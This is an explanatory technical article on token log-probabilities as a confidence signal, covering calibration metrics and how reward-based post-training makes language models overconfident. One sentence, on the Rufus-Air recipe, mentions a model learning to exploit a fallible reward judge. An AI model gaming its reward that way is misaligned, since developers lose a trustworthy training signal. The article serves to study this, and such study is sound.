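# Token log-probabilities as a confidence signal after post-training, in reasoning models and through commercial APIs

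## What token log-probabilities are and how their reliability is measured

A large language model writes text in short pieces called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Developers use log-probabilities to find answers that may be wrong. When an answer's probability is low, software can flag it, send it to a person, or put the question to a stronger model. This is useful only if low-probability answers are mostly wrong, which they tend to be in models trained only to predict text. Later training, which turns such a model into a chat assistant or a system that reasons at length before it answers, weakens the link between low probability and error. Some companies that sell access to these models also do not return log-probabilities.

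Every token has a log-probability, so we learn little from the fact that one exists. Working out which event it gives the probability of takes more care, and a developer who pays to use another company's model may be unable to see the log-probabilities at all.

### From raw scores to log-probabilities

A token is a word or part of a word. At each step the network takes in all the text so far and puts out one raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

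$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $K$ is the size of the vocabulary. The results are all positive and add up to 1.

When a prompt gives a question with four options and ends in "Answer:", the next token should be a letter, and the letters' probabilities indicate the model's confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measures confidence this way on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 disciplines. In a hypothetical example, the letters get the raw scores below, and every other token scores too low to matter.

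| Option | Raw score | Probability | Log-probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| B | 3.75 | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| C | 2.70 | 0.07 | −2.66 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| D | 1.85 | 0.03 | −3.51 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

A log-probability of 0 means a probability of 100%. Each halving of the probability subtracts about 0.69, and there is no lower limit. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023), a model sorted the headline "Tennis Champion Showcases Hidden Talents in Symphony Orchestra Debut" into one of four news categories. It assigned the token "Art" a log-probability of −0.028, or 97.2%, and "Sports" a log-probability of −4.278, or 1.4%.

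The last two columns of the table show the effect of temperature, a sampling setting. The software divides every logit by the temperature $T$, applies the softmax, and draws the next token at random from the result. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling, so the logits are not needed. As $T$ falls towards 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, and as $T$ grows, the probabilities of all the tokens approach equality. The order of the tokens never changes. The same operation can correct badly calibrated probabilities if $T$ is fitted to labelled examples. The effect on a whole text is less predictable, because the software applies the temperature to one token at a time. Mattei and Loureiro built a two-token toy model in which raising the temperature makes the complete outputs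 less varied over part of the temperature range.

### The probability of a whole answer

Most answers run to several tokens. The probability of the sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the output already written, and $T$ is now the number of tokens. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 have log-probabilities of −0.105, −0.223 and −0.051, which add up to −0.380, and $e^{-0.380}$ is 0.68.

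This figure falls as an answer gets longer, even when every token is likely. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give a product of only 0.36. A common correction is to take the geometric mean, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, which is 0.88 in the three-token example. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that this correction has had empirical success but has little theoretical justification. It assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is not always true.

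Because a token's probability is conditioned on everything before it, the same answer can have very different probabilities in different contexts. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and changed only the text before each answer. The geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities averaged 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The answers were the same in both cases, so their correctness was too. For a model that reasons before it answers, the text before the answer includes all of that reasoning.

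### Several wordings, one answer

Asked for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris". These are different strings, and the probability of the right answer is divided among them. Kuhn and colleagues give an example with numbers: if "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, then the most probable string has only an even chance, while the meaning "Paris" has 0.9. To get the probability of a meaning $c$, one adds up all the strings $s$ that express it:

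$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* and showed that it can reverse a model's choice. When the options for the most populous nation in North America were "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 gave "USA" the higher probability. When "U.S. of A." replaced "USA", GPT-3 favored "Canada", because hardly anyone writes "U.S. of A.". Option letters avoid most of this problem, which is one reason so much calibration research uses multiple-choice questions.

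A low token probability sometimes reflects uncertainty about how to phrase the text, so a program can be wrong to read it as doubt about the content. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model completing the sentence "My least favorite TV show" gave a probability of 49.25% to "is", which would continue the sentence, and the same probability to "My", which would start it over.

A long answer has too many possible wordings to list, so researchers estimate the sum of their probabilities by sampling. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many answers at temperature 1, use another language model to reduce each to a short canonical form, and take the share of the most common form as the confidence. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compared two measures of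 how much a model's answers vary, one based on exact strings and one based on meanings. Across 30 combinations of task and model, the measure based on meanings was better at telling wrong answers from right ones, scoring 0.790 against 0.691 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

Even then, 0.9 is the probability that the model will write something that means "Paris", which can differ from the probability that Paris is the capital. A model that has learned a common misconception can assign nearly all of its probability to wordings of the wrong answer. A model is calibrated when its probability of giving an answer matches the probability that the answer is correct. Whether it is calibrated has to be tested empirically.

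### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally, for a predicted answer $\hat{Y}$, a correct answer $Y$ and a confidence $\hat{P}$:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

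This is a property of a set of answers. A single answer with a probability of 0.8 is either right or wrong, and neither outcome is enough to judge whether 0.8 was the right probability.

To check calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

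$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and three bins hold the results.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| High | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

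The ECE is 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.14. Most of it comes from the high-confidence bin, where a user would rely on the model most.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all 100 answers go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.65, the accuracy is 0.53 and the ECE is 0.12, because the slight underconfidence at the bottom cancels part of the overconfidence at the top. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) complain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins. The complaint is fair, though the effect may be modest. Kim and Kang compared the ECE of token probabilities with the ECE of confidence that the models stated as numbers. Estimating ECE in another way changed the difference between the two by 0.005 to 0.027, while changing the text before the answer changed it by 0.287.

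Researchers also differ in what they count as a prediction. Guo and colleagues score only the top answer, so the four-option question above would contribute one entry, 0.70. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense score all four options, so the same question would contribute 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, each marked right or wrong. ECEs from the two procedures are not comparable.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

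$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

An answer given with confidence 0.70 has a squared error of 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right, the expected squared error of reporting $p$ is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest at $p = q$, so overstating or understating confidence increases it. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

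### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A confidence score used as a warning must have good discrimination as well as good calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines AUROC more intuitively, as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

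The two properties can come apart completely. Imagine ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and two ways of scoring them.

| Scoring | Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | ECE (ten equal bins) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| Constant | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

The inflated scores are badly calibrated because they average 0.98 when only 70% of the answers are right, but a threshold at 0.97 separates every wrong answer from the right ones. The constant score is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The Brier score reflects both properties, and here the constant score does better on it, which is a reason not to rely on the Brier score alone. Inflated scores are also much easier to fix. A developer with some labelled examples can map 0.99 and 0.95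 to better values, but no mapping can separate ten answers that all have the same score.

Researchers disagree about which property to report. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because the signals it compares have scales too crude or distorted to read as probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it does not measure whether the confidence values match actual accuracy. Software that holds back the least certain tenth of answers needs only the ranking, but a person who sees "90% sure" on a screen needs about 90% of such answers to be correct. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking the spread of the scores alongside the ECE, because scores that nearly all sit at one value are of little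 use even when the ECE is low.

The preceding text also affects how token probabilities rank answers. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the AUROC of the token probabilities was 0.568 when the answers followed the bare question and 0.757 when they followed the prompt that had produced them. A change of scale alone cannot change AUROC, so the order of the answers must have changed.

### The stages of training

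Models go through several kinds of training, and each can change these probabilities. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes open models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Many researchers call a pretrained model a base model. All training after pretraining is post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training the model to predict tokens, now on prompts paired with good replies. Preference training then makes the model more likely to produce replies that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Olmo 3 was trained with a simpler related method, direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

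The last stage in this order is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tülu 3*. The model attempts a problem, and a program checks the final answer. In the version that Yaldiz and colleagues use, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, regardless of the probability the model gave it. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) distinguishes preference training, where the reward comes from a learned model of preferences, from RLVR, where it comes from a program such as a unit test.

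The order of the last training stages varies, so the label "post-trained" doesn't indicate which kind of reward a model was trained on last. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable problems first and preference rewards at the end. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) also puts checkable rewards early, to shorten the time in which a model can learn to exploit a fallible judge.

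### Levels of access

How much of this an outsider can measure depends on what the developer releases. If the developer releases the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), anyone with enough computing power can run the model and read the probability of every token in the vocabulary, along with the network's internal states. Ettinger and colleagues also released checkpoints from each stage of training, so researchers can measure the same model before and after a given stage.

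A commercial API may instead return log-probabilities for the tokens the model writes and a few alternatives at each position; OpenAI's guide describes a limit of five. That is enough to score a four-option question, but not to compute the probability of an arbitrary wording that the model did not write.

Farquhar and colleagues had only black-box access to GPT-4, meaning they could see its text but not its probabilities or internal states, which it did not expose at the time. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the size of each group in place of its probability. On the open models, where they could test both methods, group sizes worked about as well as the exact probabilities.

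## Why next-token training gives calibrated probabilities and reward training does not

Pretraining scores a model on the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the model does best by giving each token the probability with which it occurs. Reward training scores the text the model writes. The model then does best by writing the highest-scoring answer every time, and nothing keeps its probabilities in line with how often it is right.

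### Cross-entropy loss

At each position in a training text, the model incurs a penalty equal to minus the log-probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a model meets many contexts that it can't tell apart, and that token A follows in 60% of them and token B in the other 40%. If the model gives A the probability $p$ and B the rest, its average loss is

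$$L(p) = -0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln (1-p)$$

The slope is zero where $0.6/p = 0.4/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.6$ and a loss of 0.673. The loss rises to 0.984 at $p = 0.9$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, because B still follows 40% of the time. Cross-entropy is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

This shows only that a model with the lowest possible loss is calibrated, and no real model has the lowest possible loss. A weaker condition is enough. A model is locally loss-optimal with respect to a set of adjustments if none of them would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions and right on 60% of them. Lowering the probability of its top answer to 0.6 whenever it is 0.7 would cut the loss on those questions from 0.696 to 0.673. The gain is small, but it requires only a rule that maps one confidence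 to another, with no new knowledge about any question. A simple adjustment like this one would lower the loss of any miscalibrated model.

Calibration depends on the loss on new examples, which can be high even when a model has memorised its training examples and has a low loss on those. Guo and colleagues showed that many image classifiers are badly overconfident, even though they are also trained with cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference from language models to when developers stop training. Classifier developers care about accuracy and often continue after the loss on unseen examples has begun to rise, while language-model developers watch that loss closely and stop before it rises.

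### From tokens to meanings

The argument so far covers single tokens, which is enough for multiple-choice questions answered with a letter. For free-text answers, Nakkiran and colleagues use a collapsing function, which uses the prompt and the output to assign the output to one of a finite number of classes. When the classes are meanings, "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into the same class. The model's semantic confidence is the total probability of its most probable class, and the model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often that class is correct. The mathematics works for any collapsing function, but a model may be calibrated for one and not for another.

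The adjustments now act on whole classes. For each level of confidence, an adjustment adds a number $\tau$ between −1 and 1 to the log-probability of every string in the top class, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Lowering a confidence of 0.7 to 0.6 takes a $\tau$ of about −0.44. The relative probabilities of the different wordings of "Paris" don't change. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated for a given collapsing function if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss by much.

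A language model can't adjust the probability of a whole answer directly, because it writes one token at a time. It has to start adjusting at the first token. Imagine a model that can open its answer in three ways and has a total probability of 0.70 of answering "Paris":

| First token | Probability before | Chance that the answer will then be Paris | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
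| Paris | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Rome | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The last column is each probability multiplied by $1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)g$, where $g$ is the chance in the third column, and then rescaled. After starting with "The", the model must also reduce the chance of continuing to "Paris" from 0.70 to 0.60. The total probability of "Paris" is then 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.60, as intended.

The third column is the demanding one, because at every point in the answer, including before the first word, the model needs the chance that its answer will end up in its top class. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities from these chances and the original token probabilities. Their theory therefore predicts semantic calibration when a model can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed over meanings, even if it can't predict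 which answer is right. This condition is easy to meet for a question about the capital of France but hard for a problem that takes long working to solve, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration from models that reason before answering.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition on five pretrained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They sampled each model's answers to school mathematics questions in three styles, then trained a small add-on to the model, called a LoRA adapter, to produce the same spread of final answers directly from the question. When the adapter succeeded, the original model tended to be well calibrated. This correlation, over 15 combinations of model and style, supports the theory but doesn't prove it. Researchers can use the test to predict, without an answer key, whether a model will be calibrated on a set of questions.

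### Which steps have proofs

The argument from "the model can predict its own answers" to "the model is calibrated" has three steps, and only one has a complete proof.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict its own answers, the confidence adjustments are easy for it to learn | Partly proved: a small circuit can represent them, but training might not find it |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned adjustment unused | Assumed, with support from a related theorem |
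| If no confidence adjustment lowers the loss, the model is calibrated | Proved |

The argument depends mostly on the assumption in its middle step. A related theorem by Błasiok and colleagues shows, roughly, that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, those adjustments would not lower the loss of a somewhat larger network that already has the lowest loss for its size. Training is not guaranteed to find that network, but the assumption is still plausible because it is much weaker than assuming the model is optimal overall.

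The result also covers only the confidence in the top answer. To calibrate every class at once, the model would have to exhaust a far larger set of adjustments, too large to learn from a realistic amount of data. The theory therefore gives less support for a probability of 0.1 on a model's third choice than for a probability of 0.7 on its first.

### Questions unlike the training data

Cross-entropy compares the model's predictions with the text that followed, whether or not that text was true. If most pages that raise a question give the same wrong answer, the model gets the lowest loss by assigning that answer a high probability. Nakkiran and colleagues note that TruthfulQA, a benchmark built from common misconceptions, does not meet the conditions of their theory, so miscalibration there would not contradict it.

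The theory predicts calibration only on the distribution of text a model was trained on, which is much broader than any one set of trivia questions. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining data are large and varied enough for the model to behave as if it had been trained on each ordinary question set. Even then, good calibration on average could hide overconfidence on one kind of question and underconfidence on another. To be calibrated on both, a model must be able to tell which kind it is facing. That is easy with school mathematics and pub trivia, but a company's internal documents may resemble nothing in the training data, so the argument gives a developer little reason to expect calibration on them.

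Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, so the same argument applies, with the fine-tuning replies in place of general text. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) prove a related result about how concentrated a model's answers are. They measure this by the collision probability, the chance that two independent samples are the same. For two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.36 + 0.16, or 0.52. The model's collision probability differs from its target's by at most the square root of the model's excess cross-entropy, which is how far its loss is above the minimum. If the excess is 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1.

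They also fine-tuned four chat models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had collision probabilities typically 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the human respondents. The fourth started close to the human level, but small amounts of fine-tuning made it worse. On one survey, its typical ratio to the human level rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered. After about 3,000 examples, all four models were typically within 10% of the human level. The experiment supports the claim that cross-entropy moves a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its data, given enough data. It does not test calibration on facts, because survey answers aren't right or wrong.

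### The optimum under a reward

Reward training maximises the expected score of the model's answers. Take questions that a model can't tell apart, where answer A is right in 60% of cases and answer B in 40%, and let a right answer earn 1 and a wrong one 0. A model that answers A with probability $p$ has an expected reward of

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

This is a straight line, so its highest point is at the end, where $p = 1$.

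| Probability of A | Expected reward | Expected cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.673 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.778 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.984 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | infinite |

A model that answers in proportion to the evidence scores 0.52, and one that always answers A scores 0.60. *SanSi* (2026) says that this kind of reward trains the answer and not the probability. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that if one text has the highest reward, a model that purely maximises reward will put all its probability on that text, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

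Gaining the extra 0.08 doesn't require changing the probabilities. Software that always picks the original model's most probable answer also scores 0.60, and the 0.6 probability still shows how confident the model was. Reward training builds the same choice into the probabilities, which overwrites that information.

The example assumes that the model can't tell the questions apart. A checker marks each training answer right or wrong, so if the model can learn the right answer to every training question, complete certainty on those questions is justified. The model becomes overconfident on questions it can't resolve, including new ones that resemble those it learned to answer with certainty.

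The argument so far concerns the probability of the answer's tokens. A model can also write out its confidence, and a reward that depends only on correctness doesn't push that written figure up or down, because the figure has no effect on the score (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, 2026). Developers can restore the incentive for calibration by adding a proper scoring rule to the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proves this for stated confidence.

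### Adding a KL penalty

Developers often restrain reward training by penalising the model for moving away from the version they started with, the reference model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over outputs $y$ that the new model $\pi$ writes. It is 0 when the two models are identical. Training then maximises

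$$\text{expected reward} - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximises this has a known formula:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward and $Z$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a one-line proof. The quantity to be maximised equals $\beta \ln Z - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every model, and the second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise.

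Reward training adjusts probabilities the same way as in the theory of calibration, by adding a number to an output's log-probability and then rescaling. With cross-entropy, an adjustment helps only if it brings confidence closer to accuracy. In reward training, the number is the reward divided by $\beta$, whatever the accuracy.

Suppose the reference model is perfectly calibrated and gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. The expected rewards are also 0.6 and 0.4, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The reward multiplies the probability of A by $e^6$, about 403, and the probability of B by $e^4$, about 55. The products are 242 and 21.8, so after rescaling them to sum to 1, A has a probability of 242/263.9, or about 0.92.

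| Model | Probability of A | Expected reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| Optimum | 0.92 | 0.583 | 0.259 | 0.558 |
| Always A | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.511 | 0.549 |

The penalty keeps the probability of A below 1, but the model has learned nothing about which questions have A as their answer. Although A is still right 60% of the time, the model now gives it a probability of 0.92.

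The same calculation for questions of varying difficulty, again with two possible answers, a calibrated reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, gives the following.

| Chance that the top answer is right | Its probability after reward training |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.70 | 0.992 |
| 0.80 | 0.9994 |
| 0.90 | 0.99996 |

At this idealised optimum, the probabilities are no longer calibrated, but they still discriminate between right and wrong answers as well as before, and a developer with labelled examples could map them back to calibrated values. The differences between probabilities near 1 are tiny, however. Log-probabilities can still separate 0.9994 from 0.99996, whereas fifty sampled answers would nearly always be identical in both cases.

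### When the reward comes from human preferences

In RLHF, the reward comes from a model of human preferences, which adds further distortions. Developers show raters pairs of replies and fit a reward model to their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. Under that formula, the first reply's reward minus the second's is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. If 80% of raters prefer it, the odds are 4 to 1 and the difference is $\ln 4$.

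Dividing by $\beta$ in the exponent then raises those odds to the power $1/\beta$. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this for both RLHF and direct preference optimisation, and reports that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose the reference model gives two replies equal probability and 80% of raters prefer one of them. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds of 4 to 1 become $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, so the preferred reply gets a probability of 99.9999%. At 0.01, even a split of 51 to 49 becomes 98 to 2.

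The share of raters who prefer an answer may differ from the chance that it is right, and after reward training the model assigns a probability far more extreme than that share. Slocum and colleagues conclude that token probabilities should be poorly calibrated after such training, because the model will be highly confident in nearly everything it writes.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces a second distortion to the reference model. Even with $\beta = 1$, where the power causes no distortion, the final odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's. If the reference model favors one reply by 99 to 1 and raters prefer the other by 70 to 30, the trained model will still choose the reply that raters liked less about 98% of the time. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse,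 the model practically ignores a minority preference. When they drew pairs of replies from two open models, the reference model usually favored one reply almost completely, perhaps because the replies differed in length and longer texts have much lower probabilities.

Raters may also reinforce replies that were already probable under the model. Skobelev and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang and colleagues that people tend to prefer replies to which the pretrained model gives a higher probability, even when the replies are matched on correctness. If the reward contains a term $c \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for this preference, the optimum raises the reference probabilities to the power $1 + c/\beta$ and renormalizes them. With $c$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, the power is 2, and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to the probabilities of whole answers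 has the same effect, but training makes the change permanent.

Reward models also score confident wording higher. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this by appending a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to replies from RewardBench, a set of paired replies in which one is labelled as better. When two copies of a better reply differed only in this line, one reward model scored the confident copy higher in 2,884 cases and the unconfident copy higher in 89. For the worse replies, the counts were 2,598 and 374. When the worse reply in each pair carried high confidence and the better one low confidence, the model preferred the worse reply in 59% of pairs, up from 8% with no confidence lines. A second model, trained with direct preference optimisation, had a weaker bias in the same direction, with counts of 1,780 and 1,205 for copies of the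 better replies.

This experiment shows that RLHF can reward a model for stating a confidence of "9" whether or not its answer is right. It gives no direct evidence about the probability of the answer's tokens. Overconfidence in stated scores and overconfidence in token probabilities have separate causes, so fixing one may not fix the other.

### Would a stronger penalty or a better reward model help?

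*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with a KL penalty, the optimum gives every answer a probability above zero, and concludes that the model cannot collapse onto a few outputs. The proof is correct, but it allows probabilities as low as 0.0001%, so it does not show that the penalty preserves calibration, which requires the probabilities to be accurate.

A larger $\beta$ reduces the distortion. In the example with answers A and B, $\beta = 1$ leaves A at 0.65 instead of 0.92, but the expected reward is then only 0.529, barely above the 0.520 the model started with. A strong penalty protects calibration mainly by preventing the training from having much effect, which defeats the purpose of the training. For training on checkable problems, Dymetman notes that several recent papers recommend dropping the penalty altogether because they consider it too restrictive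 for long reasoning.

A better reward model would not remove the effect either. The rewards in the example equalled the true chances of being right, and the probability of A still rose to 0.92. Similarly, the bias that Xiao and colleagues describe persists even with a reward model that represents human preferences perfectly. They show that it also persists if other measures in the same family replace the KL divergence. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the reversed form of the KL divergence, which many researchers had expected to preserve variety.

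Slocum and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising expected reward, and holds that the penalty only works against the loss. The second account looks right in the example with A and B, since removing the penalty would take A from 0.92 to 1. But Slocum and colleagues are right on the narrower point that the KL penalty both keeps the model near the reference and keeps its outputs varied, so a developer who lowers $\beta$ to let the model move away from the reference also gives up variety. When Slocum and colleagues weighted these two effects separately, they could choose a setting at which the model's probabilities match the raters' preferences, apart from an influence of the reference model. In their experiments, output quality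 fell at high settings for variety, and a compromise worked best.

Skobelev and colleagues don't assume that the optimum under a KL penalty is too concentrated, because that depends on the reward, the reference model and the target distribution. They are right that the formula alone doesn't settle it. If the reference model had given A a probability of only 0.2, the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ would be 0.65, close to the true 0.6. If it had given A 0.1, the optimum would be 0.45, which is too low. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward for which the optimum matches the desired distribution exactly. That reward is the scaled logarithm of the ratio between the desired probability and the reference probability, so designing it requires already knowing the right probabilities.

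The doubt is much weaker when the reference model is calibrated, as the first argument gives reason to expect after pretraining. Suppose each answer's probability equals its chance of being right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The most probable answer then also has the highest expected reward, so the formula multiplies its probability by a larger factor than that of any less likely answer. Unless all the answers were equally likely to begin with, its probability rises for every value of $\beta$ and any number of answers, while its chance of being right stays the same. The model therefore becomes overconfident in its top answer.

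Real training doesn't reach the optimum exactly. Skobelev and colleagues split the gap between a trained model and its target into two parts. One comes from limited data and imperfect fitting, and more data can shrink it. The other comes from the objective and remains no matter how much data there is. In the example with A and B, the collision probability is 0.52 for the calibrated model and 0.85 at the optimum, so the objective accounts for a gap of 0.33.

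Imperfect fitting can make the concentration worse. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, of which the first three are right. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. With a weak enough penalty, the ideal result is the reference model restricted to right outputs, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Suppose the network can't represent that result and can only reach one of two others. One stays close to the ideal proportions but is wrong 7% of the time, while the other puts 88% on a single right output and is wrong 2% of the time. The concentrated model scores higher once $\beta$ falls below about 0.064, which is within the range that developers commonly use for preference training. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping training early reduces the bias, but they argue that it can't remove it because the training target is itself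 biased.

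## How much post-training changes calibration

In theory, reward training makes a calibrated model overconfident, but the theory describes an ideal optimum that real training doesn't reach, so the size of the effect in real models has to be measured. The results range from increases in ECE small enough that they could be noise to models that give every answer a probability near 1, whether it is right or wrong.

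### The first comparisons

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested four pretrained Anthropic models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on questions from MMLU, the BIG-Bench task collection and three other question sets. Each prompt listed lettered answer options, and the model's confidence in an option was the probability it assigned to that option's letter. In this format, the largest model was well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few solved examples.

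In a "quick experiment", the same researchers tested a version trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, which appeared "very miscalibrated" on all three question sets. Dividing its logits by a single temperature of 2.5 corrected most of the miscalibration, so RLHF seems to have inflated the probabilities fairly consistently.

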